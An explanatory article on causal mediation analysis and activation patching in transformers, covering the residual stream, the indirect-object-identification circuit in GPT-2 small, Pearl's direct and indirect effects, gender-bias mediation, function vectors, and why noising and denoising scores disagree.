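# Causal mediation and path analysis of transformer components, and what their negative findings can show

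## What are attention heads, paths and causal interventions?

Causal mediation analysis and path analysis are experimental methods for studying how a language model produces its output. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Training sets a transformer's numerical weights but does not produce a description of the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. They run the model on a sentence, change the output of one internal part while it runs, and measure how much the final scores change.

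If intervening on a part of the model changes the scores, that part evidently had something to do with the answer. Negative results are harder to interpret, whether an intervention leaves the answer unchanged or a search of the whole model finds nothing that looks like a procedure. Judging them requires some knowledge of the model's parts and of how to intervene on them.

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, which is very small by present standards. Researchers still use it as a test case (as in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026), largely because earlier work mapped one of its behaviours in unusual detail.

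### The residual stream and what writes to it

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which encodes the token and its position. Each position then carries its own vector up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer adds to the stream and never replaces it. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, the attention heads h₁ to h₁₂ write first and the MLP m writes second:

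x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Its output at position i is W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, where A is the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues point out that this formula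 has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it reads there and how it writes that information to the stream. The attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show what information the head moves.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer takes the stream at one position, passes it through a wide hidden layer with a non-linear function, and adds the result back at the same position, so it moves nothing between positions. Its contribution is less well understood. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts one proposal, made by Geva and colleagues in 2021, that treats MLP layers as key-value memories in which a hidden unit responds to a certain pattern in the stream and adds a vector associated with that pattern.

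### Why a running sum makes a graph

Because each component only adds to a running total, the input to any later component is the sum of the token embedding (the initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore separate the sum into its terms and examine what each contributes. The model can then be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that additivity justifies edges between distant layers, even though the program that runs the model keeps only the running total.

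The graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the embedding and the logits. A head in layer 5 (counting from 0) receives the embedding plus the output of 13 components from each of the five layers below, 66 sources in all. Each source can enter through the query, the key or the value, so the head has 198 incoming edges. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, puts the total number of edges at roughly 32,000, and summing layer by layer gives 32,491. A path is any chain of these edges, such as one from the embedding of a name to an early head, then to the query of a later head, then to the logits. Researchers choose the level of detail. Splitting the same model into single neurons, or giving every token position its own nodes, would produce a much bigger graph.

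The terms of the sum are exact for a given run, but changing one of them also changes the later ones. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* addresses the mistake of overlooking this. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway up, the stream at the top will not be the old one plus v, because the MLPs, normalisation steps and attention patterns above respond non-linearly to the altered stream. For the same reason, the separate effects of two interventions need not add up to the effect of making both together.

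### Indirect object identification

The behaviour that researchers have mapped in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model prompts such as:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Success is usually measured by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

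Experiments also need a matched prompt on which the model does something else. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by replacing the second occurrence of the subject with the other name:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right answer is now "John". The first prompt is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although the second is also a normal sentence. The logit difference, still defined as "Mary" minus "John", should be near −3.56.

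Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 heads in seven groups. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do on the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token just before was "John" |
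| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find the record at "went" and produce a similar signal by that route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", fetch the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Add little in normal running, but take over the copying when a researcher disables the name movers |
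| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |

Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice, rule it out, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues ran only a preliminary check on the MLP layers. The model could still do the task when they disabled any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they disabled all the MLPs after the first. This means the MLPs do something that IOI requires, but the account doesn't explain what they do.

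### Ablation and patching

At the final "to" of the clean prompt, head 9.9 outputs a vector that mostly promotes "Mary". Ablating the head means removing that contribution, and there are three common ways to do this.

Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

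Mean ablation replaces the vector with the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is duplicated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, using the same sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

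Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted one above, this removes information about "Mary" and inserts a vector that promotes "John", so the logit difference can fall further than under either of the other methods.

Activation patching is the general operation of replacing an activation (the output of a component on a particular input) with its value from another run. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, the experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves every head's output, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and notes the logit difference. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one head's output overwritten by the saved clean value. The score is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

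patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. If the clean run gives 3.56, the corrupted run −3.56 and the patched run −1.78, the effect is 0.25. A sweep repeats the third run for every head. Patching clean values into a corrupted run goes by the name of denoising. The reverse, corrupted values into a clean run, is noising, which is the same thing as resample ablation with the corrupted prompt as the source.

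An advantage of patching over ablation is that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the text is English has much the same output in both runs, so patching it has little effect. The prompts can also share less obvious features. If the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", every name has changed, but the right answer is still the first name in the sentence. Patching with this pair can find heads that carry the answer's identity but will miss heads that carry only its position.

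### What a mechanism claim adds

Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads together at the final "to". With the heads' normal values, the mean logit difference was 3.55. With values from prompts like the corrupted one, where "Mary" is the repeated name, it fell to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The four heads therefore matter a great deal, but they could be passing on the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or the position where it first appeared ("avoid the second name"), because this corruption changes both.

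Patching in activations from two other kinds of prompt separates the effects of the position and name signals. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. Patching from prompts of this form gave −0.99, meaning the model switched to "John", although the right answer to the source prompt is still "Mary". Patching from prompts that change the repeated name but keep its position gave 1.77. Both signals affect the output, but position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues then tested the duplicate token and induction heads, which come one step earlier in the chain. Altering the position signal in those heads produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name at a fixed position produced less than 8%.

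A mechanism claim goes further than the claim that these heads matter. It specifies which information the components carry, from where, to where, and how the receiving component uses it. Here, the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John" pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads at "to". These pass it into the queries of the name movers, which use it to avoid attending to that position. Any of these four parts of the claim can be wrong while the others are right, and each predicts experimental results that could have turned out otherwise.

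Definitions of "mechanism" vary in strictness. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, borrow a definition from the study of causality, in which a mechanism is a causal chain from cause to effect, and note that interpretability researchers often use the word more loosely. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an account that identifies particular components, assembles them into a circuit, predicts behaviour on new examples and can be tested by intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the gaps that such an account has to close. Finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Showing that the output depends on a component does not show what the component does. Knowing the role of each component does not explain how the roles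 depend on one another.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the second gap with zebra finches. Silencing a certain brain region immediately stops a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own contribution. Interventions on transformers carry a similar risk, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a component with a strong causal effect may hold only a small part of the mechanism.

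### When the search finds nothing

A null result does not prove that the patched component plays no role. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, explains that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That holds in simple cases. But when Zhang and Nanda swept all the heads of GPT-2 small with the IOI prompts above, only one of the three name movers passed their threshold for detection. A researcher who took the sweep as proof that the other heads play no role would have wrongly ruled out two of the heads that write the answer, and could also have missed the backup heads, which matter mainly when others fail.

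For IOI, later experiments can correct such a mistake because the circuit is known in outline. Usually the circuit is not known even in outline. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports seven activation-patching tests, each more specific than the last, that looked for where an authority cue acts on a model. None established more restoration in the cases that changed than in the controls, and none yielded a stable, compact target for intervention. These results are compatible with two explanations. Susceptibility to authority may be spread across the model and vary with context, or there may be a compact mechanism that the seven tests were too limited to recover. Continuing to look for a compact mechanism is worthwhile only if the second explanation is true.

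## What does causal mediation analysis measure in a transformer?

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and statistics for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In a transformer, the prompt is the treatment and a component's activation is the mediator. Mediation analysis distinguishes several effects that could all be called a component's "importance", and a patch that changes nothing shows only that one of them is zero.

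### A drug with a side effect

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed how to separate direct from indirect effects without assuming that effects are linear. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) connected the idea to causal graphs and gave what is now the standard example, in which a drug treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works.

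Let A be the treatment (1 with the drug, 0 without), M the amount of aspirin and Y the recovery. M(1) is the amount a patient would take if treated, and M(0) the amount if untreated. Y(a, M(a′)) is the recovery of a patient who gets treatment a but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment a′. When a′ = a, this is the patient's ordinary recovery under treatment a; otherwise, it is the result of a combination that doesn't occur naturally.

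The total effect compares the two natural cases, with E standing for the average over patients:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

For the direct effect, Pearl gives everyone the drug but keeps each patient's aspirin at its untreated level:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

This is the natural direct effect. A manufacturer planning to remove the headaches could use it to judge whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin. "Natural" means that each patient keeps their own aspirin dose. A controlled direct effect is the difference between Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) when everyone takes the same dose m, so it can depend on m.

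Indirect effects have no controlled version, since no fixed dose of aspirin would stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken with it:

E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

### Two quantities called the natural indirect effect

Pearl called this last quantity the natural indirect effect. But one could also leave the drug on and take the extra aspirin away:

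E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

Many papers call this second quantity the natural indirect effect, which is Pearl's term, including Chen and Lin's *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) attributes the quantity to Pearl, although his own formula has the treatment off. Robins and Greenland called it the total indirect effect. VanderWeele's *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect into Direct, Indirect, and Interactive Effects* (2013) uses "pure indirect effect" only for the part of it that is Pearl's quantity, and shows that the remainder is an interaction between treatment and mediator. "Pure" and "total" are safer names because "natural" is used for both quantities.

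The pure and total indirect effects can be very different. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The treated patient recovers, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug fails without aspirin, and the pure indirect effect is 0 because aspirin fails without the drug. The total indirect effect is 1 because taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents the recovery. Someone who measured only the pure indirect effect might conclude that aspirin was irrelevant.

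The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect, because Y(1, M(0)) cancels when their definitions are added. If the pure indirect effect replaces the total indirect effect, the sum equals the total effect only when the interaction is zero on average, as it is in any linear system.

For a transformer, let a = 0 be the corrupted prompt and a = 1 the clean one. M(a) is a component's output, such as that of head 9.9 at the final "to" token, and Y is the logit difference.

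| Quantity | Definition | How to get it in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Clean score minus corrupted score |
| Pure indirect effect (Pearl's natural indirect effect) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Denoising: put the head's clean output into the corrupted run and measure the rise |
| Total indirect effect (Chen and Lin's natural indirect effect) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | Noising: put the head's corrupted output into the clean run and measure the fall |
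| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Score of the noised run minus the corrupted score |

In the earlier IOI example, the total effect is 7.12 and the pure indirect effect is 1.78. The normalised patching effect is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect, which gives 0.25, the fraction of the lost behaviour that the patch restored.

"Direct" means only "not through this mediator". The direct effect relative to head 9.9 includes everything the other 143 heads contribute that does not pass through head 9.9. The indirect effect includes every route out of head 9.9, whether straight to the logits or through later components. Separating those routes requires path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in the same paper. The labels depend on which prompt counts as untreated. If the clean prompt were the baseline, noising would measure the pure indirect effect, with the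 sign reversed.

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

Researchers cannot observe Y(1, M(0)) in any clinical trial. Robins and Greenland show that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every patient spends time both on and off the drug, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Researchers see each patient on the drug with the treated level of aspirin and off the drug with the untreated level, but never on the drug with the untreated level. Robins and Greenland also show that adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give biased estimates.

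Epidemiologists therefore have to estimate the hybrid from assumptions, and Chen and Lin set out the usual four. The first three are that, after adjustment for measured background factors, no hidden factor confounds treatment with mediator, treatment with outcome, or mediator with outcome. The fourth, cross-world independence, is that the outcome a patient would have under one treatment and a given dose is independent of the dose the same patient would take under the other treatment. No experiment can test this, because one patient can't be in both situations. Naimi (2014) lists it among the main obstacles to interpreting natural effects.

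In the simplest case, with no confounding at all, Pearl's formula for the pure indirect effect is

Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, M = m] × (P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0))

The bracketed term measures how much the drug changes aspirin use, and the first factor measures how recovery varies with aspirin use among the untreated. The formula combines data from different people to estimate something nobody experienced.

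Researchers need none of this for a transformer, because they can run the same prompt repeatedly with any activation set to any value. Y(1, M(0)) is the score of one such run. Nothing outside the prompt and the weights can influence both a head and the logits, so there is no unmeasured confounding. Transformers do have many intermediate confounders, which are variables that the treatment changes and that then affect both mediator and outcome. For example, the S-inhibition heads respond to the prompt, feed head 9.9, and also affect the logits through the other name movers. Such confounders break the standard formulas for human data, but they cause no problem here because overwriting the output of head 9.9 sets the mediator regardless of what happened upstream.

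### What the researcher still has to choose

The effect is exact for a given pair of prompts, but its size depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment. The researcher chooses the contrast between the prompts and the unit to patch. Mueller and colleagues list single neurons, groups of neurons, heads, MLP outputs and whole layers as possible units, along with directions in activation space that match no single neuron and take an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, to find. The patch can cover one token position or all of them, and the metric can be a probability, a ratio of probabilities or a logit difference. The researcher also averages the effect over a set of prompts, so a head that helps on half of them and hurts on the other half can have an average effect of zero.

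Interpretability researchers also use "indirect effect" more loosely than Pearl did. Mueller and colleagues define it as the change in any metric when the mediator is set to any alternative value, including zero or its average over many inputs. This definition covers ablation, but a head's output would rarely be zero on another prompt. Zero ablation therefore measures a causal effect of the ablation, which is not necessarily the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the head.

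### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application of the method to language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit it with popularising causal work on neurons and heads. Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that make "she" more likely than "he" after "The nurse said that". They measured y, the probability of the anti-stereotypical word ("he") divided by that of the stereotypical one ("she"). In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, so y rises to 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

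To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the mediator to the value it takes under "man". This is the pure indirect effect with the "nurse" prompt as baseline. The procedure is the same as denoising, although neither prompt is corrupted in any ordinary sense.

They studied neurons and heads on different data. For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and patched at the profession word. For heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer), and changed "she" to "he". They patched only the attention weights from the final word, not the head's whole output. This loses little here because the prompts differ only in their last word, so the values at earlier positions are identical. If the prompts differed earlier, the same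 patch would miss any change in the content that a head moves.

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Patching ten heads, picked one at a time for the largest gain, matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six picked were in layers 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated, but it doesn't show that the other 134 heads do nothing, because Vig and colleagues also found that many heads reduce the effect, and opposing contributions can cancel out.

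As a control, they repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 small with random weights, and the concentration in the middle layers disappeared. The total effect also fell, from 112.28 in the trained model to 0.12 on the profession prompts, and from 0.25 to 0.07 on Winobias, the set that contains the nurse and farmer sentence. Their filtering may partly explain the smaller drop on Winobias. They removed prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one, which produces a positive average even from noise. Without the filter, the trained model's effect on Winobias was only 0.115. The absence of the middle-layer pattern in the random model is therefore more convincing than the difference in effect size.

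Whether the effects of single neurons add up to their joint effect depends partly on the metric. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while patching all of them at once gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as synergistic, but ratios multiply, so some of this gap would arise even if the neurons acted independently. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would sum to 4 and their joint effect would be 1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 49.5. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio, so on that scale the same effects would add up exactly. Attention heads had much smaller effects, and their sum differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

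Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects on attention nearly summed to the total effect, which surprised them in such a non-linear model. The sum is close when the pure and total indirect effects agree, so they compared the two across all heads and all Winobias examples. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the two directions of patching agreed well on average but less closely in individual cases. This may not hold for larger effects, because a total effect of 0.25 is a modest change in a ratio, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough range. The change in the IOI experiments is larger, enough to reverse the sign of the logit difference.

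The main results for GPT-2 held under three other measures of the effect, and two other left-to-right language models showed similar patterns. Results were mixed for BERT and related models, which fill in blanks. These models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens, and in BERT-large the effect looked concentrated under one scoring rule and diffuse under another.

### Heads that carry a task

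In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the method to in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given several words paired with their opposites and then a new word, the model should produce the new word's opposite. To corrupt the prompts, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples so the pairs no longer demonstrated a consistent task.

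Their patch differs from the IOI version in one respect. They did not copy a head's output from a single matched prompt, but averaged it over many intact prompts for the same task and inserted the average into the shuffled prompt. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one query word and keeps what the prompts have in common, which is mainly the task. The causal indirect effect of a head is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

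CIE = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head patched) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

The average indirect effect (AIE) is a denoising measure that averages a head's indirect effect over prompts and then over tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest AIE. Most were in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of these heads' average outputs, which Todd and colleagues call a function vector, can induce the task in prompts with no examples.

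A low AIE is weaker evidence than a high one. Averaging over tasks lowers the score of a head that serves only one of them. The shuffled prompts were also only partly corrupted. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of queries correctly on them across six representative tasks, and a patch has less to restore when the model can already guess the task. The search covered only attention heads, so the ranking contains no information about the MLP layers.

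### Different contrasts find different heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on the choice of prompts for their analysis in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B short sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow one of two rules. Under ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model finished another correctly 95% of the time.

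They wanted to separate heads that represent a token's role in the rule from heads that represent the token itself. For roles, they paired prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

- dog lamp dog, tree cup … (ABA, so the answer is "tree")
- lamp dog dog, cup tree … (ABB, so the answer is again "tree")

Yang and colleagues patched activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. Patching a head that carries the literal answer should make no difference, because the answer is "tree" in both. Patching a head that carries the role "repeat the second token" should push the model towards "cup", which is wrong for both original prompts. To find heads that carry literal tokens, they kept the rule and swapped only the last two words, pairing "dog lamp dog, tree cup" with "dog lamp dog, cup tree". Here, patching a head that carries the role should have no effect, and patching one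 that carries the token should push the model towards "cup".

The score is the change in the logit difference between the answer that the hypothesis predicts and the original answer. Yang and colleagues averaged it over both rules, using 20 randomly chosen prompts that the model had answered correctly. By combining the two contrasts with different token positions, they found three groups of heads:

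| Contrast | Position of the patch | Heads found | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Last token of each complete example | Symbol abstraction heads, which turn tokens into roles | Early layers |
| Role | End of the prompt | Symbolic induction heads, which predict the next role | Intermediate layers |
| Token | End of the prompt | Retrieval heads, which turn the predicted role back into a token | Later layers |

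A retrieval head can have a large indirect effect under the token contrast and none under the role contrast, in the same model and on the same task, so anyone who ran only the role experiment would miss it. When Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs directly, the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still carried some information about which token was present, so the contrasts do not show that the representations are purely abstract.

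They also computed the AIE for every head in Llama3-70B, using shuffled examples as Todd and colleagues had. The AIE correlated strongly with the score for symbolic induction heads (r = 0.82), and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two measures identify essentially the same heads. The score barely correlated (r = 0.13) with a standard test for ordinary induction heads, which checks whether a head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Two different kinds of corruption therefore led to much the same heads, which makes it less likely that either ranking is an accident of its prompts.

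## Why do two ways of patching the same head disagree?

Denoising measures a head's effect in the corrupted run, while noising measures it in the clean run. If the head's influence depends on what the other components are doing, the two scores differ, sometimes by enough to move a head from the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

Suppose that four runs give these logit differences:

| State of the rest of the model | Head's output clean | Head's output corrupted |
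|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 0 |

The denoising effect is the difference within the bottom row, 1 − 0 = 1. The noising effect is the difference within the top row, 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The gap between them, 1.5, is the interaction term. In the notation of mediation analysis:

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 4 − 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.5

The total effect of 4 then splits into three parts. Restoring the head alone gives 1, restoring everything except the head gives 1.5, and a further 1.5 appears only when both are clean. Under noising, the head's measured effect includes that last part, because corrupting the head removes it, but under denoising it does not, because the head cannot produce that part while everything else is corrupted.

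### Parts that work only together, and parts that work alone

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the disagreement. Suppose an outcome y depends on two components, A and B, each with the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND gate, y = min(A, B), so y is 1 only if both components are 1. In an OR gate, y = max(A, B), so either component is enough.

| Outcome | Clean score | Corrupted score | Effect of denoising A | Effect of noising A | Interaction |
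|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the AND gate, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. Denoising one component at a time would therefore miss both A and B, and noising would find both. Under the OR gate, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising identifies activations necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising identifies those sufficient to restore it.

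Calling a component "sufficient" can mislead when components work in sequence. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already includes the results of the earlier steps. A late component can therefore restore the whole behaviour by itself even though the behaviour normally depends on several earlier components.

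A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on copying tasks, including one called copy-last. Restoring the clean keys and values of the second attention layer brought accuracy on copy-last back to its clean level. But the first attention layer had already written the answer into the residual stream, where the second MLP could read it, so the model could solve the task without the second attention layer.

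The corresponding mistake with noising is to treat a small effect as proof that the model doesn't need the component. *HydraHead* (2026) interprets noising this way, taking a negligible change to mean that a component is "dispensable". If A and B form an OR gate, noising either one alone would have little effect, so both would count as dispensable, yet removing both would end the behaviour. A small effect from noising A shows only that the model doesn't need A while B is intact.

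Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show how the same problem affects automated searches for circuits. Many of these searches noise the edges of the model's graph one at a time and discard each edge that barely changes the output when noised. At an OR gate, the search discards whichever edge it tests first, since the other still carries the signal. It then keeps the remaining edge, because nothing else can replace it. Testing the edges in a different order therefore gives a different circuit. A search based on denoising has the same problem with AND gates.

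Their remedy is to search with both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as additive. They tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, then removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. For supposed AND gates, removing two edges did little more damage than removing one. For supposed OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For additive gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, while AND gates received them from heads with different roles.

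These results fit the gate picture well, but the sorting depends on the researcher's cut-off. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some additive edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues handle this by making both searches keep about the same number of edges, a working assumption that could be wrong for a given model. Effects in a real model are also a matter of degree. The head in the four-run example has a denoising effect of 1 and a noising effect of 2.5, so it behaves partly like an input to an AND gate and partly like an additive input.

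### What determines the size of the interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study the interaction term itself. Their starting point is that every component in a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream carries information past the component to later layers, and if the component is a head, the other heads in its layer also write to the stream. Later layers receive the component's output mixed with the contents of the bypass.

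Let z be the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the later layers compute from it. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean changes the component's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by a vector δ_B. The four runs correspond to four values of z: the corrupted value, that value plus δ_M, plus δ_B, and plus both. These are the corners of a parallelogram. Denoising measures how much Ψ changes along one side, and noising how much it changes along the opposite side. Both sides have the same length and direction, so the results can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes between them, which requires Ψ to be curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

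INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The interaction is zero if the new prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the later layers add their effects, as any linear function would. Attention, normalisation and the MLPs' activation functions are nonlinear, so a transformer generally has some interaction.

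Because the interaction depends on the product of the two lengths, it shrinks faster than the effects do as the changes get smaller. Suppose y = A × B. If both variables go from 1 to 2, the denoising effect of A is 1, the noising effect is 2 and the interaction is 1. If both go only from 1 to 1.1, the effects are 0.10 and 0.11, and the interaction is 0.01. Making the change ten times smaller reduces the denoising effect tenfold and the interaction a hundredfold. Prompts that barely differ should therefore give similar scores in both directions. This would explain why Vig and colleagues found close agreement between the two scores when they changed a single pronoun.

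Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the prediction by ranking all of a model's heads by each effect and computing Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
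| IOI | The two names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The prompts of Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
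| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

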